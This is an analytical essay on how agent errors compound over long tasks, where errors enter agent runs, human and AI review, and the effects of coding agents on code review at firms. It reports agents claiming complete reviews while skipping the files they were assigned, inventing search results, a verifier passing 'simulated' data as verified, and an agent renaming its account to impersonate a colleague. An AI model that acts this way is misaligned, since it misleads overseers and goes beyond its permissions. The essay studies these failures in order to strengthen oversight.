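An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes 69 steps without an error about half the time, and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. If drafting a legal filing takes 100 steps, about 63 of every 100 drafts will be faulty. A lawyer who catches 80 percent of the faulty drafts will still file about 13 of them. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, about 10 drafts will be faulty and the lawyer will file about 2 of them.

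Agents still fail at many long tasks. OpenAI estimated the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

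Agents complete more of the longer tasks than the simple formula predicts. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, agents that complete 46 percent of the shorter tasks would complete 0.46², or 21 percent, of the longer ones, but they complete 35 percent. One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for running models. If agents had an 80 percent chance of success at half of all three-hour tasks and a 12 percent chance at the other half, they would complete 46 percent overall. If each task became twice as long, they would still complete 33 percent. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to complete it.

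### When agents repair their own mistakes

The formula counts a run as a failure after one wrong step, but an agent that opens the wrong file can notice and open the right one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model such repairs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where a run is sound, contains an uncorrected error, or is beyond repair. Suppose the agent makes an error in 1 percent of steps, and each further step with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of ruining the run for good. If the agent never repairs anything, 37 percent of 100-step runs end up sound. A 5 percent chance of repairing the error at each step raises that to 59 percent, and a 25 percent chance raises it to 83 percent.

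With enough checking, agents can complete extremely long tasks. Wang and colleagues cite work by Meyerson and others, who used AI to complete a million-step task without an error by splitting it into small pieces, checking each piece and taking votes. If each step were 99 percent reliable and no errors were repaired, the chance of an error-free run would be practically zero. But the method requires steps that a system can check one at a time, and legal research is harder to divide that way.

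Agents also notice some errors more readily than others. In an experiment by Kraishan, which Wang and colleagues describe, agents used tools with planted faults and flagged an explicit error in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. An agent that can't open a document will probably report the problem, but it may well copy a wrong date into the draft. So the errors that reach the lawyer are likely to be the plausible ones, which are harder to catch.

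An agent's own account of what it checked may not help much. Smyth and others found that coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

### When one error leads to another

An error can also make the next one more likely. Sinha and others gave AI models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps. Because the researchers planted the errors, the effect can't be due to some tasks being harder than others. Lee found something similar by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After an agent departed from the usual sequence of actions, its next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

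Weaker evidence comes from an early coding agent that used GPT-4. When it tried to edit a program, it eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. The difficulty of the program may explain part of that gap, because agents fail more edits on hard programs.

An error that causes more errors makes a run harder to repair and bunches the errors together. If every step has to be right, the later errors don't make failure more likely, because the first error has already made the run fail. Suppose agents make 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each. If the errors are scattered at random, about 63 runs contain at least one, compared with about 18 if the errors come in groups of five. When errors are grouped, the lawyer receives fewer faulty drafts, but each has more wrong with it.

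A reviewer should be more likely to notice a problem in a draft with five errors than in a draft with one, unless the later errors follow logically from the first. In that case the draft is consistent, and its parts appear to support each other. OpenAI had this kind of problem with mathematical results from an internal model, which it released on October 6, 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

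### Where errors enter a long run

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent AI systems. They had Claude read the full record of each run and identify the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In most runs, the agents were trying to answer questions by searching websites and files.

The typical fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run and became visible after a further two-thirds of it. In 42 percent of runs, an agent made a bad decision although it had the information to make a good one. In 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done. Seventy-two runs ended with a wrong answer and 23 with no answer, so about three-quarters of the failures would have looked like finished work to the person receiving them.

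In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem.

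Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs. A run in which the agents fixed every mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out, so the study doesn't show that agents rarely repair their mistakes. It is better evidence about what the unrepaired errors look like.

Claude also judged which safeguards could have reached each error.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct safeguard |
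|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 |
| Fixing the task's goals and limits at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for stopping runs that stall | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

Human review does badly here, but the runs involved no people, so this result is a guess about what a reviewer would have seen. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with any of the safeguards, and they haven't yet had people check Claude's records. In 88 of the runs, they could compare the step where Claude said the error began with the step that human annotators had called decisive. The two were within one step in 59 percent of cases, and when they differed, Claude's was usually earlier. This reasonably supports the finding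 that errors enter early, but the ranking of the safeguards is much less certain.

### Teams of agents

Splitting work among several agents can make errors grow or shrink, depending on how they pass information to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment that planted an error in six systems and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, each passing its results to the next, the error spread one step at a time.

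Wang and colleagues describe a larger test of this, in which Zhou and others introduced faults into the messages between agents in 29,000 runs. When messages were faulty, teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3 percent of their tasks. Teams with a flat structure completed 53 percent, because correct information could still reach the other agents by another route. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign of a problem.

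*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams of AI agents to a single agent. It divides the team's error rate by the single agent's, so a result above 1 means that working as a team adds errors. The results were about 1.1 to 1.3, and teams with some form of verification limited errors better than teams whose agents worked independently.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes much larger factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator, apparently from a different way of counting errors. Teams can't generally fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because if the single agent failed more than 6 percent of the time, the team's failure rate would have to exceed 100 percent.

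The same paper explains why a coordinator helps. If n agents each do a separate part of the work and one bad part spoils the whole, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent doing one part. If a coordinator catches a share d of the bad parts, the limit falls to n · (1 − d). With ten agents and a coordinator who catches 80 percent of the bad parts, the team fails at most twice as often as one agent.

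It may be possible to predict which teams spread errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in the material they receive, and used this to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of team. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A firm could use measurements like these to decide where a check would help most.

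### When agents make the same mistakes

Shared blind spots weaken a coordinator or a vote, just as they weaken one AI system's review of another. Suppose three agents each do every step of a 100-step task, the majority decides, and each agent is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.03 percent of steps, and 97 percent of runs come out right. If half of each agent's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong in about 0.5 percent of steps, and only 60 percent of runs come out right.

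Shared errors are also much harder for a person to find, because they don't produce disagreement. Suppose a lawyer reviews a step only when the three agents disagree. If the agents' errors are independent, one agent almost always dissents when the vote is wrong, so the lawyer reviews nearly all the wrong votes. If half the errors are shared, the agents are unanimous in more than 98 percent of the wrong votes, and the lawyer never reviews those. Even if a lawyer did check one, the three matching answers might make them less suspicious.

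The human and the AI can also miss the same errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory where a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI system notices 70 percent. If their misses are independent, only 6 percent of hazards go unnoticed. That rises to 10 percent if the AI misses half of the hazards that the researcher misses, and to 20 percent, the same as for the researcher alone, if it misses all of them.

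Radpour expects AI that checks people's work to miss mostly different things than people do, because software doesn't get tired or distracted. Radpour doesn't measure whether this is true. When people check the AI's work instead, they see its answer before or soon after forming their own, and Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. The dermatology physicians deferred in this way when they gave up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

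A checker who uses different information from the previous step is less likely to repeat its mistake. For example, a second agent could search the original documents instead of reading the first agent's summary, and a lawyer could do the same for a few of the most important points in the case.

### When a final check is enough

Checking only at the end wastes some of the agent's work but may be cheaper than using more of a person's time. Suppose again that an agent takes 100 steps at 99 percent reliability, and that the person checking it catches every error. If the person checks only at the end and the agent starts over after a failure, a good result takes an average of 273 steps and 2.7 checks. If the person checks after every ten steps and the agent redoes only the groups of ten that contain an error, a good result takes an average of 111 steps and 11 checks. The extra checks save money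 only if each costs less than about 20 of the agent's steps, which is unlikely if a lawyer does the checking but quite possible if an automatic test does.

A final check is therefore often enough if errors are visible in the finished work and the agent has done no damage and can start again. The person may not have to check every result either. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 hospital cases. One question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and the researchers calculated the effect of having a person review the audits with the lowest confidence.

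GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach a target of 76 percent accuracy, people would have to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. To meet the target, reviewers would also have to get at least 81 percent of their cases right with GPT-5.4, compared with 68 percent with Sonnet 5.

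Chatrath and colleagues didn't test any reviewers and assumed they would be right 90 percent of the time. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because many audits share the same confidence rating and a slightly different cutoff can send many more of them to review. The 76 percent target is also low, since by their figures about 16 percent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed audits and 22 percent of GPT-5.4's would still be wrong.

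### When to check earlier

Many firms have people step in partway through. In a survey of 86 AI systems in use, which Wang and colleagues cite, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. The agents probably needed help more often than one would expect from the arithmetic about wasted steps, and some errors are much easier to deal with early.

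In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so returning to an earlier saved point would only have repeated it. A lawyer who reads the agent's plan before the research starts has a page or two to check and can catch a mistake before anything depends on it. However, only 32 of the runs already had evidence against the error in the record when it entered. In the others, the lawyer would have had to notice the problem from their own knowledge or check again later.

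A check before an action is also useful when nobody can undo the action. In a simulated company that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked at the end would have found no files and the agent's account still under the wrong name.

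That agent took 98 actions, and only two of them, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside its own work. If it had needed permission for just those two, a person reading the short requests would have had a good chance of noticing that both were wrong. Someone asked to approve all 98 actions might well have stopped reading before reaching them.

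## Does the time saved go into judgment? Evidence from software

The focus effect depends on people giving the remaining tasks the time that AI saves. If the firm uses that time to produce more instead, each decision may get the same attention as before, or less.

Software is the best place to find out whether people spend the time saved on judgment, because few other office jobs leave such a detailed record of people checking work. AI writes much of the code at many firms, and a second programmer usually reads each change before it goes into the product. The review software records when someone submitted the change, when a colleague first looked at it, what the colleague wrote, and when they approved it.

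Code review helps catch faults, but where a firm requires approval, even a perfect change must wait for someone to read it, so slow review also holds back output. The evidence therefore concerns both the value of careful review and the errors that get past it.

### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

The most useful study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms analyze their engineers' activity. They combined records of code, tasks and calendars with the dates each firm adopted AI tools. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

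Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Suppose engineers at one firm submit 30 percent more changes after it adopts agents, while engineers at a firm that has not yet adopted them submit 7 percent more over the same period. Chen and Stratton would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to the agents.

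This method works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents as part of a wider push to speed up its engineers, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the whole push.

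Woodruff reports these effects of adopting agents from the November version:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time under active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% |

A finished task here is one that engineers have marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. The increase in finished tasks is less than a third of the increase in code, and it is only borderline significant. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had practically no effect on finished tasks.

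The estimates have changed a lot in a short time. The August version, which used data up to March 2026, found 30 percent more code but no significant increase in finished tasks, and ruled out an increase above 12 percent, a limit below the November estimate. The agents may have improved, or firms may have learned to use them, but the set of firms also changed between versions.

Counting tasks would understate the gain if engineers were taking on bigger ones. In the August version, Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no sign that the average task had grown. They also found no significant change in employment.

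### Where the freed hours went

Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labor spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. The extra review would use up all the time saved on coding if engineers had previously spent about half as much time reviewing as coding. So a good part of the saved time seems to have gone into judgment.

But reviewers also had more to read. Dividing one estimate by another gives a rough idea of how much attention the code received. Review labor rose by about 6 percent per submitted change and hardly at all per line of code. It rose by about 26 percent per finished task, because each task took more code and more changes.

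The 58.5 percent increase in active review time does not necessarily contradict this, because much of the extra time probably passes while authors make corrections. If reviewers had spent that much longer reading each change, with 35.7 percent more changes to review, review labor would have more than doubled. The August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which is consistent with more time spent on corrections.

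These ratios combine separate estimates, each with its own margin of error, so small differences between them mean little. Still, reviewers seem to have worked more because there was more code and it needed more fixing, not because of the focus effect.

The saved time may also be smaller than it first appeared. In Atlassian's annual survey of developers, the share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. Atlassian sells tools to software teams, and its survey measures only what people believe they saved. Their idea of a normal week's work may have changed as they got used to the tools.

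### Is review the bottleneck?

Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much firms gain from faster coding. That would make coding and review complements, as the O-ring argument requires. In a CES function with equal weights on coding and review, and with review held fixed, 44 percent more code raises output by 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 1, by 18 percent if it is 0.5, and by 13.7 percent if it is about 0.22. An elasticity of 0.22 would mean very strong complementarity, but the 13.7 percent estimate is borderline and doesn't rule out the milder cases.

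Review labor rose almost exactly as much as code did, but finished work rose by much less, so a shortage of reviewers' hours can't be the whole explanation. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this because AI can change the quality of code in it as well as the quantity. If agents write longer or worse code, reviewers can work 43 percent more and still finish only a little more.

Other data show an even larger gap between code and finished software. Researchers at MIT and Wharton followed more than 100,000 developers and found that the latest AI tools increased lines of code by 741 percent but software releases by only 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because an agent can write 500 lines where a person would write 50. The 741 percent figure is probably also higher than Chen and Stratton's because theirs is an average over everyone at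 a firm, including engineers who hardly use the tools.

The MIT and Wharton researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution from how quickly the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. Their estimate implies that AI and human work are still mostly complements, according to *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a newsletter from DX, which sells measurements of developer productivity. DX also asks whether the shrinkage is a lasting feature of software or just shows that firms haven't reorganized yet, a question that can't be answered with an elasticity estimated in 2026.

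Chen and Stratton's projections depend heavily on whether review gets faster. Woodruff reports that if review stays at its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. It seems unlikely that review will stay at its current pace for five years, given that 79.1 percent of the firms already have AI review tools. The projections are more useful as estimates of how much firms could gain from faster review than as forecasts.

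A bottleneck makes an hour of review more valuable, but it can also make careful review more expensive. Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and spends 30 minutes on each change, and each approved change is worth $500 to the firm. With no queue, spending ten more minutes on a change costs the firm about $17 in wages. With a long queue, those ten minutes delay a third of another change, worth about $167, so the extra care has to prevent ten times as much damage to be worthwhile.

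Firms also cannot easily hire more reviewers. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. A new employee would need time to learn the code before judging changes to it.

### Meta lets some changes through without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on the same pressure inside one company, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The amount of code in an average change put through by a person grew by 105.9 percent in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and the paper attributes more than 80 percent of that rise to AI agents. If both figures cover the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

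Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without waiting for a person. It first excludes sensitive code, such as anything covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. The reviewer must place everything in the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign sends the change to a person. Normally, only the safest 5 percent of changes written by people qualify, while the safest half can qualify if they come from AI agents running approved, well-tested instructions.

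RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the product. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers undid them one-third as often.

Those comparisons are weak evidence about whether AI reviews better than people, because Meta chose the changes for their low risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews it. Randomly assigning some of the eligible changes to human reviewers would give better evidence. Adams and colleagues report that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but the experts were judging in hindsight and for the company that built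 the system.

RADAR's stated aim is to free people for the riskier changes. If it took over the safest half of all changes and these caused almost no incidents, the changes left to people would have nearly twice the overall incident rate, and the average human review would be nearly twice as valuable. Adams and colleagues don't report whether reviewers now spend longer on each risky change or just review more of them. They do report that the median RADAR review takes 35 percent less time than the median human review.

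### What AI reviewers do for the people who use them

Most firms use AI as an assistant to the human reviewer. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large, unnamed software company and then surveyed 2,590 others there. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

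Seventy-one percent of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14 percent disagreed. The interviews suggest that the shift happened partly because AI now catches many small mistakes. But some developers said they looked only at the broad design because they had too much to read and no time for the details.

| Since AI-assisted coding began | More | Less |
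|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

The table gives the share of developers who said each problem had become more or less frequent. One interviewee said that colleagues who submit code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

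This seems at odds with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers wrote more comments and spent more time. Both can be true if reviewers do more work in total but still review such code less thoroughly than it needs. Chen and Stratton also measured what people did at 655 firms, while the survey covers how people at one firm feel about it. About 9 percent of those invited took the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

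Developers who save time by writing code with AI are often not the ones who read it. An author who saves three hours could spend one checking the result, but has little reason to if a colleague will check it anyway. When Newman and colleagues asked which changes to the process had helped most, the most popular choice was expecting authors to review their own code, by hand or with AI, before submitting it. Giving reviewers more information about the author's intent came a close second. Both changes call for authors to spend some of the saved time on judgment.

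At this company, 82 percent of all respondents had used AI to review code, and most of them used it at least half the time. Of those asked about its effects, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of developers' use of AI for review and exposure to AI comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, so these results don't show that it fails to save time. One interviewee, for example, built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. To measure the effect, a firm would have to give AI reviewers to some teams and not others.

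Jellyfish describes an in-house test closer to that. After it turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its engineers, they merged more than twice as many changes but wrote no more code, so the average change must have shrunk by more than half. Smaller changes are easier to read, so this may be a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the engineers did twice as much work. The test was also small, and Jellyfish sells this kind of measurement.

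AI reviewers create some new checking work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54 percent of developers said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time about whether their own review was good enough after relying on AI. Of those asked, 89 percent said they checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant. One interviewee had seen colleagues introduce new problems by changing correct code because an AI comment sounded sensible.

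### Bugs and outages

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and their estimate was a slight fall. If reviewers were overloaded, more faults should have reached customers. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving AI code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now sees the slow reviews as a sign that review still works under a heavy load, because reviewers catch the extra faults and send them back.

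That fits the extra comments and revisions, but bug reports are an incomplete measure of escaped errors. Someone must notice and report a fault, and in the silent-defects experiment people missed most defects even when they were supposed to be looking for them. A fault can also take months to appear, and the data end in August 2026. As Woodruff points out, the study has no data on outages, and firms that pay to have their engineering analyzed are probably more careful than most.

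Faros AI, another vendor of engineering analytics, reported much worse figures from two years of data on 22,000 developers. According to Anadea's *Software Development Bottlenecks*, the probability that a merged change caused a production incident rose by 242.7 percent during the period of heaviest AI adoption. The share of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent.

This is a comparison over time, so anything else that changed during those two years could have contributed, including better recording of incidents. Chen and Stratton's comparison between firms handles that problem better, but it measures bug reports, not incidents. Both results could be right if the number of bugs stayed about the same while more of them were serious, but no one has shown that this happened.

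Some individual cases have clearer causes. Woodruff reports that one of the engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. A developer in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI fix that solved one problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after merging it. These accounts show that faults in AI-written code get past review, but not that this happens more often than with code people write, since programmers also caused outages before they had AI.

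### Security flaws waiting for a fix

AI also finds more flaws in existing software than people can keep up with. Anthropic publishes a ledger of security flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

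The count is a snapshot and doesn't show how long each report had been waiting. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger, or decided that others weren't worth fixing. But even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, nearly four-fifths of the flaws would still be open.

A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, fix it without breaking anything else and get users to install the new version. AI can help with the fix, and machine-checked proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw, but maintainers still have to decide what to accept into their software.

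Delaying the fix for a known flaw, unlike delaying a new feature, leaves customers using software that an attacker could exploit, perhaps after finding the same flaw with a similar AI system. With thousands of reports in the queue, a maintainer who picks out the few dangerous ones to fix first can prevent far more harm than one who works through them in order.
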